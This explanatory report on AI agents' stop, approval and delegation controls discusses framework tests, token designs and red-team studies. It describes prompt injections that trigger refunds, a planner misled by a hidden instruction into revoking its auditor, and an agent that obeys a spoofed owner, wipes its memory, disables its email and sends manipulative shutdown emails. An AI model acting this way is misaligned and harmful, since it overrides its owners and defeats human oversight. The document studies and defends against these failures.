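| CrewAI | Has no approval gate before actions | Not tested | Yes | Yes, but it reports the timeout only afterwards |

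CrewAI asks for human feedback after a tool has run, so it has no pause that an action could bypass. All five frameworks that ask before a tool runs failed. LangGraph.js is a JavaScript version of LangGraph, so the five represent four independent designs.

### How an action gets past an approval pause

Suppose worker A merges duplicate customer records and emails the customers to confirm the change. The company requires an employee's approval for merges but not for emails.

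1. Worker A requests a merge and an email in the same step, and the framework starts both as parallel branches.
2. The merge reaches the approval gate, which suspends that branch.
3. The email branch has no gate, so the email goes out.
4. The framework reports that the run has paused, and the employee sees the request.
5. The employee rejects the merge, but the customer already has an email confirming it.

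The employee couldn't stop the email by answering faster, because it is sent before the framework returns control to anyone who could answer. Khan varied the pause from zero to two seconds, and the parallel action went ahead in all 20 runs at every setting. In a demonstration with a real web request, the request arrived 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

Khan also generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, which runs its branches in rounds, to find out which actions take effect while a workflow is paused for approval. All 577 actions in the same round as the approval request did. None of the 331 parallel actions due in later rounds did, nor did any of the 363 that came after the approval gate on its own branch. The gate therefore holds back actions that depend on it and prevents new rounds from starting, but it doesn't stop actions already running in the same round.

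### How often it would happen

The failure can occur only when a model requests several actions at once. Khan gave models ten tasks, each with one consequential tool, such as a refund, and two harmless lookups, and ran each task 100 times. GPT-4o requested the consequential action together with a lookup in 14% of the runs in which it used the consequential tool. The rate was 8% for Llama 3.3, 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while DeepSeek V4-flash never did it. The provider also mattered, as Llama's rate had been close to zero through a different one.

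Khan then connected four models to the real LangGraph software, using the three tasks most likely to cause trouble. The consequential action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. Out of 300 runs per model, this happened in 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude and none with DeepSeek. It happened in every run where the model bundled its requests.

That figure depends heavily on how Khan set up the test. The models had bundled a consequential action with harmless lookups, and the test workflow put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another. The random workflows suggest that an approval request placed directly before the consequential action would have held it, and only the lookups would have gone ahead. Khan acknowledges that the perfect match between bundling and failure is close to what the mechanism predicts. The 215 runs therefore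 show what happens when the approval request is in the wrong place, not how many deployed workflows have that fault.

Tasks with two consequential actions are more worrying, because a correctly placed gate on one action does not block the other. Khan tried five such tasks, one of which was to deploy software and notify the team. GPT-4o requested both actions in the same turn in all 500 runs.

Results from a more realistic benchmark suggest the opposite. In τ-bench, an agent handles customer-service requests for a shop or an airline. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude used tools. In 71 of them, the model requested a change that might need approval, and it never requested a lookup in the same turn. GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 turns with changes, and Claude never did. The models mostly gathered information in parallel and then made changes one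 at a time.

Khan concludes that the weakness is severe but mostly doesn't surface in everyday use, which seems right. But the protection comes from the models' habits, which a new model, a changed setting or an attacker can alter. About 39% of the shop tasks and 30% of the airline tasks need at least two changes, so models have many chances to request them together. When Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a customer's support ticket, GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 of 100 runs, compared with 19 for Llama, 7 for Claude and none for Gemini. With the same setup as before, the refund went through during the pause in all 121 cases.

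So at the company, the employee's right to reject a merge covers only that merge. Rejecting it doesn't pause worker A. If the email should wait too, it needs its own approval gate, or the workflow has to put it after the merge.

### Work that outlives the order to stop

The cancellation failures in the Python frameworks happen because Python can't interrupt an ordinary function that runs in a separate thread. When someone cancels the run, the framework stops waiting for the thread and reports that the run is over, but the thread carries on and sends the email. Python can interrupt an asynchronous function, which is written to give up control while it waits for something, and the asynchronous tools that Khan ran in three of the Python frameworks stopped properly. In LangGraph.js even the asynchronous tools finished their work, because JavaScript has no way to interrupt them from outside.

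Whether a cancellation works can therefore depend on how a programmer wrote one tool, which the person cancelling cannot see. An employee who believes the false report that worker A has stopped may also start a replacement, and both then work on the same records.

The frameworks varied more in how they handled time limits. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan imposed one from outside, and the action took effect after the deadline. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline until the action was complete, and only then reported a timeout. The OpenAI Agents SDK won't accept a time limit on a tool that it can't interrupt. This is less convenient for developers, but they learn during development, rather than in an emergency, that the SDK can't interrupt the tool.

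Resuming after an approval can also repeat work. LangGraph reruns the interrupted step from the beginning, so an action before the approval request in that step happens twice, as its documentation warns. The three other designs with approval gates record completed work and don't repeat it.

Moving to more durable software solves only part of the problem. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, an engine that records each finished step so that a workflow can survive a crash. Temporal didn't repeat any work when a workflow resumed, but a parallel action still went ahead while the workflow waited for approval, which Temporal's documentation doesn't rule out. A task that regularly reported back to Temporal received the cancellation and did nothing further, but the same task without those reports finished its work after the caller was notified of the cancellation. The Ruby library for MCP similarly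 relies on its tools to cooperate with a cancellation.

Users have encountered some of these failures in practice. Khan found 13 direct reports in the public issue trackers of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six concern repeated work after a resume, five concern parallel approval requests and two concern cancellation. In one report, a LlamaIndex handler ran to completion after its run was cancelled or timed out, although LlamaIndex passed Khan's timeout test.

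None of the five reports about parallel approvals describes an action that took effect while someone was deciding, so the most serious failure has no confirmed case in real use. The reports document related but less serious bugs in how LangGraph handles several pending approvals. The lack of reports isn't reassuring, because an operator might not notice an early action or might blame the tool for it. We can't estimate a failure rate from the 13 reports, because nobody knows how many runs they came from.

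### A gate that every action must pass

A framework that runs branches in parallel has three options when one branch needs approval. It can hold back the other branches' actions until the decision, which slows the work. It can let them go ahead, as the tested frameworks do. Or it can check every action, just before it takes effect, against a record of what is paused, rejected or cancelled. Khan argues for placing that check outside the framework, so that it can serve several frameworks without each of them having to be fixed.

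Khan's gate, SoundGate, is a separate program. Before a tool does anything that affects the outside world, it sends the gate the identity of the run, a key for the particular action and a note of whether the action needs approval. The gate then checks, in this order:

1. Has someone cancelled the run? If so, it refuses.
2. Has it already released this action? If so, it refuses the duplicate.
3. Has someone rejected this action? If so, it refuses.
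4. Does the action need approval? If so, it holds the action until a decision arrives. If not, it releases it.

The tool acts only after a release. A leftover thread from a cancelled run can still try to send its email, but the gate blocks it. Lookups don't go through the gate, so the agent can keep reading while a merge waits. When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with the gate in place, no consequential action took effect during a pause.

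The email in the earlier example would still go out unless the company marked it as needing approval or cancelled the run. The gate only holds actions that someone has decided should wait.

The gate adds little delay. In 20 τ-bench shop conversations, which took half a minute or more each, it added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each change and at most 3.3. It released all 20 legitimate changes. Approval was immediate in this test, so these figures exclude the time a person would take to decide. A version that saves each decision to disk, so a crash can't erase it, took about 7 to 11 milliseconds under most loads.

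Connecting a Python tool to the gate takes only 22 lines of code. As with Redell's forwarder, it is harder to ensure that nothing bypasses the gate, because a developer has to find every tool that can change anything, and any tool they miss runs without approval.

Khan's stronger versions use Linux to block network routes around the gate. One puts the tools in a network compartment from which they can reach only the gate, and another has the kernel refuse connections to any other address. If developers forget to route a tool through the gate, it then fails with an error instead of bypassing the gate unnoticed. Neither method covers files or other channels on the same machine, which need further restrictions. On other operating systems, the company would have to build an equivalent or rely on its developers to route every tool through the gate.

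No such gate can recall a payment it has already released or detect a mistaken decision. If an employee approves the wrong merge, or the auditor cancels a healthy run because of a forged log entry, the gate will still carry out that decision.

A working gate also concentrates the power to stop. The tools must refuse to act when the gate is unavailable, because otherwise an attacker could bypass the gate by crashing it. But this gives anyone who can crash the gate an unintended right to stop every agent that depends on it. Held actions also wait indefinitely by default. Khan proposes a timer that rejects an action if nobody decides within a set period, so that an employee's absence leads to a clear refusal.

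The company still has to decide who may send orders to the gate. Khan's version accepts an approval or rejection only with a code computed from a secret key, so worker A can't approve its own merges unless it obtains the key. Khan describes no similar check on orders to cancel a run, and the code that tools use to submit actions can also send those orders. If the company installed the gate as described, worker A might be able to cancel the auditor's run once it knew the run's identifier, much as Unix lets programs under one account kill one another.

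## Delegation tokens: whoever granted the authority can withdraw it

If worker A can cancel the auditor's run just by knowing its identifier, the gate needs better proof that a stop order comes from someone entitled to give it. Signed tokens can provide that proof. The employee who orders the database job issues a token to the planner, the planner issues tokens with narrower permissions to its workers, and each token records the token it was derived from. Anyone who checks a request can then trace the permission back to a person.

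The chain also suggests the rule that whoever granted an authority can withdraw it, which ends any authority others derived from it. Every ancestor in the chain can therefore stop its descendants.

### Restrictions that nobody can remove

These tokens descend from macaroons, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues designed for sharing access between online services (*Macaroons*, 2014). Anyone holding a macaroon can add a restriction, called a caveat, without contacting the service that issued it. The design relies on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work backwards from the code to the key.

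Suppose the database service has a secret key *K* and issues a token with the random identifier *n*:

1. The service computes *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *n*) and gives the planner *n* and *s*₀.
2. The planner wants worker A to use only the customer table. It computes *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "table = customers") and gives worker A the identifier, the caveat and *s*₁, but not *s*₀.
3. Worker A wants a helper to read records without changing them. It computes *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "operation = read") and gives the helper the identifier, both caveats and *s*₂.
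4. When the helper makes a request, the service starts from *K* and recomputes the codes in order. It accepts the request if the last code matches and the request satisfies both caveats.

To remove the caveat about the customer table, worker A would need *s*₀, which it never received and can't derive from *s*₁.

A caveat can also require a fresh proof from a third party, such as a service that checks whether anyone has revoked the token. Whoever runs that service has the authority to stop the token's holder, because they can withhold the proof.

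Macaroons have a drawback for agents that work across several companies. Only the service that holds *K* can check a macaroon, so every other checkpoint has to send it to that service to be checked.

### Tokens for agents

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) replaces the shared key with public-key signatures, so any checkpoint with the original issuer's public key can check the whole chain offline. The holder also signs each request with a private key, so a stolen token is useless without that key. A child token can't add tools, loosen the limits on a tool's inputs or outlive its parent. Niyikiza submitted the design as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, which has not adopted it as a standard.

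*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) also limits how many times an agent may use a token. A child token can't allow more calls or have a longer lifetime than its parent, and it must allow fewer further levels of delegation. Before each call, a gateway checks whether any link from the agent back to the original token has been revoked.

Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) give an example of such a chain in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*. A traveller gives a coordinating agent called Atlas a budget of $5,000 for a trip to Paris, and Atlas gives a flight agent $1,500 of it. Atlas can revoke the flight agent's token, for example when the traveller changes the plan, and the traveller can revoke Atlas's token as an "emergency stop". A booking service that then checks the flight agent's chain finds that Atlas's token has been revoked,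 and can refuse the booking.

### A planner, a worker and an auditor

Niyikiza's format has no built-in stop right, but it can treat pausing an agent as a tool like any other. A program that controls the agents' processes would provide the tool and check the tokens. Suppose the company wants the auditor to be able to pause worker A for ten minutes, but not to kill it or pass the right on. The tokens might look like this, leaving out the agents' other permissions:

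| Field | Planner | Worker A | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| `jti`, the token's identifier | P1 | W1 | A1 |
| `iss`, who signed it | Company server | Planner | Planner |
| `iat` and `exp`, start and expiry | 09:00 to 13:00 | 09:05 to 10:05 | 09:05 to 13:00 |
| `del_depth`, steps from the root | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `del_max_depth`, deepest step allowed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `par_hash`, a fingerprint of the parent | None | P1 | P1 |
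| `tools` | Merge records in any table; pause worker A or B for up to 3,600 seconds; kill worker A or B | Merge records in the customer table | Pause worker A for up to 600 seconds |

At 09:40 the auditor notices that worker A is deleting records of different people who share a name. It requests a 600-second pause, attaches P1 and A1, and signs the request. The checkpoint verifies the signatures, confirms that A1 stays within P1's limits and suspends worker A. A request to kill worker A would fail because A1 doesn't include that tool. If the auditor made a token for a helper, the checkpoint would reject it because the helper would be two steps from the root. *DelegateGuard* uses a countdown instead, and refuses any delegation from a grant whose countdown has reached zero or that is no longer active.

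The ten-minute limit applies to each call, and Niyikiza warns that the tokens don't restrict how many times an agent uses a permission. The auditor could therefore ask for another pause every ten minutes and keep worker A idle until its token expires. Adding Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's call budget, set to one call, would prevent this.

The ban on transferring the right to pause worker A also has a limit, because a helper without a token can still persuade the auditor to use that right.

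### Who signs the auditor's token

In the table, the planner signed A1, so the planner can withdraw it. Suppose the planner reads an instruction hidden in a customer record and concludes that the merges must finish by ten o'clock. It revokes A1 at 09:39, the auditor's request fails a minute later, and worker A carries on deleting. The checkpoint has worked as designed, because an ancestor withdrew authority it had granted, but the planner has cancelled the check on its own work.

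The planner could get the same result without revoking anything. It could give the auditor a five-minute token and not renew it, or issue one that covers only worker B.

The company can avoid this by having its own server sign the auditor's token, A1. The token then has no parent, and setting its maximum depth to zero still prevents the auditor from passing it on.

| | Planner signs A1 | Company server signs A1 |
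|---|---|---|
| Who can withdraw the auditor's right | The planner or the company | Only the company |
| Must the planner be able to pause worker A? | Yes, because it can't grant more than it has | No |
| What happens to the auditor if the company revokes P1 | It loses its right too | It keeps its right |
| Workers that the planner creates later | The planner decides whether to include them | The company has to find a way to include them |

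The third row matters in an emergency. If the company revokes P1 to stop a faulty planner, an auditor that depends on P1 loses its power to pause agents at the moment when somebody has to deal with the planner's unfinished work.

The last row shows the main difficulty with signing from the root. If A1 covers only worker A, the planner can start another worker, C, to do the same merges. A1 could instead cover every agent whose chain includes P1, as long as the program that pauses agents can look up their chains.

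The company could also use macaroons, putting a caveat in the planner's own token that requires a fresh proof from the auditor for every merge. The planner can't remove the caveat, so worker C would inherit it, and the auditor could stop all the merges by withholding its proof. But the merges would also stop if the auditor crashed, and the auditor would have much more power than a single ten-minute pause gives it.

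When the company's server, as the root, signs both the planner's token and the auditor's, whoever controls that server can withdraw both. Niyikiza's design has no way to detect or constrain a malicious root.

### Testing a broker against hijacked agents

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, built a broker that enforces rules of this kind between agents and their tools. They assumed that an attacker controls everything the agent's language model writes, and tested four threats:

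- **Confused deputy:** planted text leads an agent to use its legitimate authority for the attacker.
- **Token theft:** the attacker copies an agent's token and uses it from somewhere else.
- **Privilege escalation:** planted text leads an agent to seek or use permissions that its task doesn't need.
- **Compromised subagent:** the attacker takes over a subagent and uses whatever authority it has.

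For comparison, they wrote a "default runtime" modelled on common practice, in which all agents share one broad credential and each agent decides by its own reasoning whether to allow an action. The broker instead gives each subagent a short-lived token that covers only its subtask and works only with that subagent's verified identity. The broker also checks every tool call itself. All four attacks succeeded against the default runtime and failed against the broker.

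The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its own design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 randomly generated scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised subagent could reach all 8,100 under the default runtime and an average of 1.5 under the broker. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a language model takes to respond.

These results mostly confirm that the design does what its rules require. The default runtime had none of the protections under test, so it was bound to fail. The figure of 1.5 is the average size of the subtasks delegated in the scenarios. The broker is about 160 lines of Python, and Dantuluri and Sundi haven't connected it to any of the agent frameworks they examined or tested it with a live model. They also haven't released the code, and their company, VotalAI, sells a related product. They acknowledge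 that an attacker who can present a victim's identity can still use the victim's stolen token.

In one of the 11 attacks, an agent presented a token derived from one that had already been revoked, and the broker refused it. So revoking a token can also block the tokens derived from it, provided every call passes through a broker that has a record of the revocation. The paper doesn't measure how quickly a revocation would reach several separate checkpoints. The broker also wouldn't have stopped worker A's wrong merges, because merging customer records was worker A's task.

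Existing software falls well short of this design. Dantuluri and Sundi found that the default settings of LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of their eight requirements, which include narrowing permissions at each step and revoking them promptly. MCP's authorisation rules partly cover revocation but don't narrow permissions from one agent to the next. Dantuluri and Sundi also cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which more than 40% offered tools without any authentication, and a server can't enforce a withdrawal if it doesn't check who is calling.

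### Offline checks and short lifetimes

A checkpoint can verify the chain of delegation in Niyikiza's tokens without contacting anyone, which makes the tokens convenient but hard to withdraw. The checkpoint can't learn that an earlier delegator in the chain has withdrawn authority. Niyikiza leaves revocation out of the design, calls the trade-off inherent, and recommends short token lifetimes.

The established web standard for revocation doesn't fill the gap. Chen and Su (2026) point out in *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* that it works on individual tokens, which suits a single application better than a chain of agents. Subramanian and Sengupta consider three ways to make a withdrawal reach the whole chain:

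- Give every token a lifetime of about five minutes and make agents renew it. A withdrawal takes effect at the next renewal, at the cost of frequent requests.
- Have the service check every ancestor before it acts. This can cut off any branch of the chain, but the delay grows with the number of levels.
- Publish a compact cryptographic summary of the valid tokens for services to check against. This involves more complicated cryptography.

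Sweeney's *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (2026) gives up offline checking. A central server takes part in every delegation and uses the stored credentials on the agents' behalf, so a withdrawal at the top of the chain can take effect throughout it at once. According to Sweeney, no existing standard can withdraw authority throughout a chain within a second. However, agents can't work when they can't reach the server.

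An agent with a short-lived token stops unless someone renews its authority, rather than continuing until someone stops it, as it would with a long-lived token. This helps when an orchestrator crashes and leaves its subagents running. If the orchestrator has to sign their renewals, they lose their authority within one token lifetime. But a fault in the renewal system would stop every healthy agent that depends on it. A withdrawal also may not take effect for a full token lifetime, so if worker A merges 20 records a minute, a five-minute token allows up to 100 more merges after the employee decides to stop it.

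Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao add an automatic stop that responds to behaviour. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and every anomaly, including a refused request, reduces the score by 30%. After two anomalies the agent loses its write permissions, and after three the system revokes everything and isolates it. At the default settings, an agent needs about 79 normal actions to recover from one anomaly. The automatic stop can contain a hijacked agent before any ancestor notices, but it also lets an attacker stop an agent by planting text that makes the agent request three forbidden actions.

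### Work already in the queue

Revoking a token doesn't help if the service that does the work has stopped checking it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give an example that fits the database job closely:

1. Worker A puts a batch of merges in a queue at another service.
2. The employee cancels the job and gets a confirmation.
3. The employee revokes the token, and worker A's process ends.
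4. The other service takes the batch from the queue and carries out the merges.

Each of the employee's actions worked, but the merges still happened. Zhu and Wang therefore define a stricter goal, root-scoped quiescence. A root is an original grant of authority, such as the employee's. A carrier is anything that can keep that authority in effect after the agent is gone, such as a queued message, a timer or a second credential. A sink is a place where a request takes effect, such as the database.

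Reaching quiescence starts with a root cut, which retires the current version of the grant so that nobody can issue or widen permissions under it. Each sink then installs a fence and rejects any later request that relies on the retired version. The root is quiescent once every sink has a fence, there is a receipt for every relevant action a sink accepted before its fence, and every carrier has ended or moved to another valid grant. Messages between services must be tracked separately, because two services can each report no remaining work while a message is in transit between them.

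Moving to another grant can let an agent that works for several people keep working when one of them withdraws authority. Suppose the sales and billing departments have separately authorised worker B to correct addresses. Stopping everything below the sales department would also stop its work for billing. Zhu and Wang would let worker B continue a job if billing's grant is sufficient for it and the system explicitly switches the job to that grant. A job that needs both grants has to stop. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called VERA in which a shared agent similarly keeps its access as long as one independent chain of authorisation remains valid.

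The protocol gives one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means that the grant can't cause anything new at the listed sinks, "not quiescent" means that something is known to still be live, and "indeterminate" means that evidence is missing. Missing evidence never counts as a successful stop, however long one waits. Zhu and Wang prove that nobody can always reach a definite verdict if an outside service doesn't list its pending work or install a fence, because a service with nothing left to do looks the same as one with a delayed action.

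The protocol was tested in 17 cases on a local system. In the main comparison, a separate process scheduled an action, acknowledged an order to cancel it, and then submitted it anyway.

| Measures taken | Cases | Did the late action take effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Yes, in both |
| Cancellation and root cut | 1 | Yes |
| Cancellation, root cut and fence | 2 | No |

The fence also worked after a restart and against a process that had loaded its data before the cutoff. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 records that Zhu and Wang had deliberately altered.

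The action and the order of events were otherwise the same, so the difference in outcome came from the fence. But the test used only harmless entries in a local file and involved no outside service, so it can't show that real email or payment providers would install fences. The company can put one on its own database, but an ancestor can fully stop an agent only if the services where that agent has left work cooperate.

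### A stop right that stops working

An ancestor can also lose its power to stop an agent while keeping the formal right to do so. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) describes a delivery network in which one group of agents plans routes, a second checks them and a third dispatches vehicles. At first every delivery needs a new route, so the supervisor can close a region by withholding its routes. Later the checking agents learn to store approved routes for reuse, and repair agents learn to restore broken communication links. Deliveries get faster, and no agent exceeds its permissions. But when the supervisor next withholds the routes to a region, the dispatchers use stored ones and vehicles keep arriving.

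Han and Boyle express the requirement as a set of workable interventions. At any point in the system's history *h*,

*F*ₕ = {*J* : Risk(*J*) ≤ *ε* and Service(*J*) ≥ *u*},

where *J* is an intervention that the supervisor is authorised to make, *ε* is the highest acceptable risk that the forbidden effect still occurs, and *u* is the least useful service that must continue. As the system changes, *F*ₕ must never become empty. Withholding routes used to belong to the set, but once the agents store routes, its risk rises above *ε*. Shutting everything down doesn't qualify either, because it leaves no service.

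Han and Boyle propose switching to a new method of control before the old one fails. For example, the supervisor could require a current authorisation for the region each time a vehicle leaves. The company would test this new gate, give the supervisor the right to use it, carry over any closures already in force, and only then stop relying on the routes. They acknowledge that adding the gate is easy once someone knows about the bypass, but that foreseeing the bypass is hard. Their paper is a research proposal and reports no experiment.

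The proposal does identify a weakness in letting ancestors manage everything beneath them. A planner allowed to reorganise its workers' tasks can make the auditor's pause useless without touching the auditor's token, for instance by letting worker A queue its merges elsewhere. Han and Boyle argue that permission to speed up the work shouldn't include permission to weaken a stop. They also suggest separating the right to restrict a system from the right to restore it, because stopping needs less evidence than restarting. The auditor could then pause worker A at once, but someone else would have to approve restarting it.

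### Who has no stop right

Under the ancestor rule, worker B can't stop worker A because they are siblings in the chain. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao explicitly state that agents outside a chain of delegation can exchange messages with the agents in it but can't use their authority. This restriction protects worker A from a faulty worker B, but worker B can only report the missing records and rely on the planner or auditor to act.

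Descendants can't stop their ancestors either. If the planner is at fault, its workers can refuse to cooperate, but they can't take away its token.

People outside the company have even less power. A customer whose record worker A deletes never granted it any authority, so the customer has none to withdraw. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) proposes a partial solution for organisations that share data, in which the data's owner limits what a partner's subagents may obtain, even though the owner isn't part of the partner's chain. But the limit doesn't prevent a parent agent from looking up the data itself and pasting it into a subagent's instructions. The proposal also helps only outsiders who control something the agent needs. The customer's record is already in the company's database, so the customer has to persuade someone at the company to stop worker A.

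## Agents that obeyed a stranger's order to shut down

A customer without the right to stop an agent can only try to persuade someone who has it. If that someone is an AI agent, it may be easy to persuade. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026) let researchers freely test six working agents, and one agent accepted a shutdown order from a stranger who had copied its owner's name.

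### Six agents and twenty researchers

The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging accounts, files and tools so it can act as a personal assistant. Four used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to a Discord server, where it talked to its owner, other people and other agents. The agents could run any command on their machines, in some cases with administrator powers, and could edit the files that held their own instructions and memory.

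Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. They were looking for single examples of failure, so the study shows what can happen but not how often.

The set-up also went against OpenClaw's security guide, which assumes that everyone sharing an agent trusts one another and advises giving hostile users separate installations and credentials. The results are therefore weak evidence of how OpenClaw behaves when used as intended. But an agent that reads email or customer records takes in strangers' text even if only its owner can chat with it.

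### Requests from people who were not the owner

Researchers asked the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, to list, create and transfer files. The agents mostly complied, even though the researchers didn't own them. When a researcher claimed that a request was urgent, Ash, a Kimi agent, provided a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that researcher, and later the text of nine. The agents refused requests that looked suspicious, and one turned down more than 14 versions of a request with fake administrator tags. The agents seem to have considered whether a request looked harmful, but much less often whether the person had any right to make it.

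Some requests led an agent to disable a service. A researcher asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed resetting its whole email account. It got the researcher's approval twice, then disabled its own email. The owner had to reinstall the email service, and the secret was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Asking twice gave no protection because Ash asked the researcher, not the owner who would lose the service.

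In a separate test, the same researcher disabled an email server by sending ten messages with attachments of about 10 MB each. Doing this required only an address to write to, without any permission to stop anything.

Ash also agreed to leave a server when a researcher told it to. It had published the names of six researchers without their consent, and this one had objected and rejected every remedy it offered. Ash began turning other users away, although only an administrator could remove it. After more than an hour, its owner told it to stay, and it complied at once.

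### The false owner

In the spoofing case, a researcher repeatedly asked Ash for other people's information. Ash refused and said such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris". This failed in the same channel because Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID had not changed. But when the researcher opened a new private channel, Ash could no longer see the earlier conversation and accepted the name.

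Ash followed the researcher's orders to wipe the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, take a new name and reassign administrative access. Agents of Chaos' *Memory Dashboard* (2026), an interactive record of the agents' files, shows that at the end of the session Ash was named "Amber" and the attacker still controlled its memory file. Ash got its old name back only in a separate recovery session.

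It is less clear whether Ash ever shut down. Shapira and colleagues write in their summary that it complied with a system shutdown, but in a caption in the first version of the paper they write only that it "begins preparing" one. Ash rewrote its memory file twice during the attack, ten minutes apart, so it ran for at least that long. The loss of control is better documented and was arguably worse for the owner, who could have restarted a stopped agent but instead had one running under someone else's orders.

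### What a capability would have changed

Ash was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it used its own authority to halt its machine and rewrite its files for a researcher who had no such authority. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent Discord ID into the agent's instructions. That would have exposed the false Chris, but the model would still do the checking, and the ID doesn't help when an order arrives by email. OpenClaw has since moved some checks outside the model. According to it-huset's *Phase 3 — Security*, a third-party guide, a March 2026 release accepts configuration and debugging commands only from the owner.

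Suppose instead that a separate program controls Ash's machine and shuts it down only for someone who presents a capability for Ash, such as a signed token. A stranger wouldn't get a token by using the name "Chris" or opening a new channel. But Ash would also have to lose its own ways of shutting itself down. As long as it has an administrator's command line, it can halt the machine when a stranger asks, or delete the files it needs to work.

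A capability offers no protection when its rightful holder is persuaded to use it, and the study has two examples. In the first, an owner saw agents replying to each other, mistook this for an endless loop, panicked and shut down an agent called Flux. A user had been prompting the agents every few messages. The owner had the right to stop Flux, so any permission scheme would have allowed the shutdown.

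The second case also involves Ash. A researcher talked it into co-writing a "constitution" for the Discord server, kept the document editable, and later added a rule telling Ash to get other agents to shut down. Ash refused such planted rules about half the time, but the researcher reworded a rule after each refusal, and Ash eventually complied every time. Even without rewording, five independent attempts, each with a 50% chance, would succeed at least once 97% of the time. Ash sent Flux six manipulative emails. Requiring a capability to stop Flux wouldn't have blocked them, because an email is only a request. Ash also expelled people whom the researcher had listed as banned. A capability check would have allowed this, because Ash had real authority over the server.

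### Exposing a tool and authorising its use

If an agent can be misled this easily, the next safeguard is a check on its actions before it takes them. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, looked for such a check in the public source code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service.

The audit separates capability gating from per-call authorisation. Capability gating, which uses "capability" more loosely than Hardy does, controls which tools an agent can see. Per-call authorisation determines whether a particular call may go ahead with the values the model has filled in. Frameworks often check that these values have the right format, but an attacker's bank account number would pass that check.

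By default, all three had capability gating but no per-call authorisation. Stripe's toolkit can restrict which kinds of action an agent may take, but within those limits it passes on whatever amount or customer the model supplies. Developers can add their own checks, and the audit didn't cover Stripe's remote servers. To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic fed LangChain a model output that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain carried it out against a mock payment system. LlamaIndex had the same gap.

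In a companion test of 27 models, planted text presented a forbidden action as part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models. This matters for the right to stop other agents because a company is likely to give a dull, high-volume job like reading logs to a cheap model.

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, checks each call against rules that a human operator wrote. It blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised requests from an AI attacker that could see why each earlier attempt had failed, and it allowed all 10 legitimate calls. These tests were small and run by the gate's designer, and an early version approved a payment whose amount was "not a number".

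### The same gate on a stop tool

A tool for stopping another agent might take the target, the kind of stop and its length as inputs. If the company's auditor can see this tool and nothing checks the calls, the auditor can stop any agent it can name. This is how the forged customer record got worker B shut down. ScopeGate's checks, except for the last one, apply quite well to this tool.

| Check | On a payment | On a stop |
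|---|---|---|
| Permitted values | Verified accounts only | Worker A only, and only a pause |
| Ceiling | A maximum amount | 600 seconds |
| Key for each action | No duplicate payments | One alert can't cause two pauses |
| If the check itself fails | Refuse | Refuse, so worker A carries on deleting |

The company might prefer worker A to pause briefly when a check fails, because refusing a stop order lets the harm continue, while a refused payment can usually be made later. But then anyone who can make the check fail can pause worker A.

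Agents created during a job are another problem. ScopeGate requires that no part of its rules come from a model's output, even indirectly, because planted text could otherwise change them. If the planner, itself a model, creates worker C, that worker isn't on the operator's list and the auditor can't stop it. Ordinary software that starts the agents would have to add each new one to the list.

*ToolFence* (2026) describes a stricter check that also looks at where each value came from, what evidence the call requires and how much of its budget is left. The company could use it to require that a target's name come from the database's own alert, never from the text of a customer record. That would block a forged record even if it named worker A, which the auditor is allowed to pause. It wouldn't stop someone from triggering a real alert.

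*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system that checks the orchestrator and each subagent separately. It uses permissions that it predicts at the start of the session from what the task will need. This approach doesn't easily cover the right to stop another agent, since merging customer records doesn't require that right unless something goes wrong, so the company would probably have to grant it separately.

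### When the stranger is right

All these controls block people without authority, even when they are right. Suppose a customer phones the company to say that their account has vanished and that their brother, who has the same name, can see their orders. The customer has noticed the fault before anyone inside the company, but has no token, so the gate blocks them just as it would block the false Chris.

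Perez separates the question of who may stop a system from the question of whose knowledge counts. Anyone can be allowed to press an escalator's stop button because the danger is obvious and pressing the button is usually safe. But an outsider may see serious harm from an AI agent without knowing which agent caused it or what stopping that agent would break.

The researcher who told Ash to leave the server was a wronged bystander with a genuine complaint, which an agent that ignored all strangers would have dismissed. But the researcher was also a saboteur, because Ash agreed to leave and turned other users away, depriving everyone else of its help.

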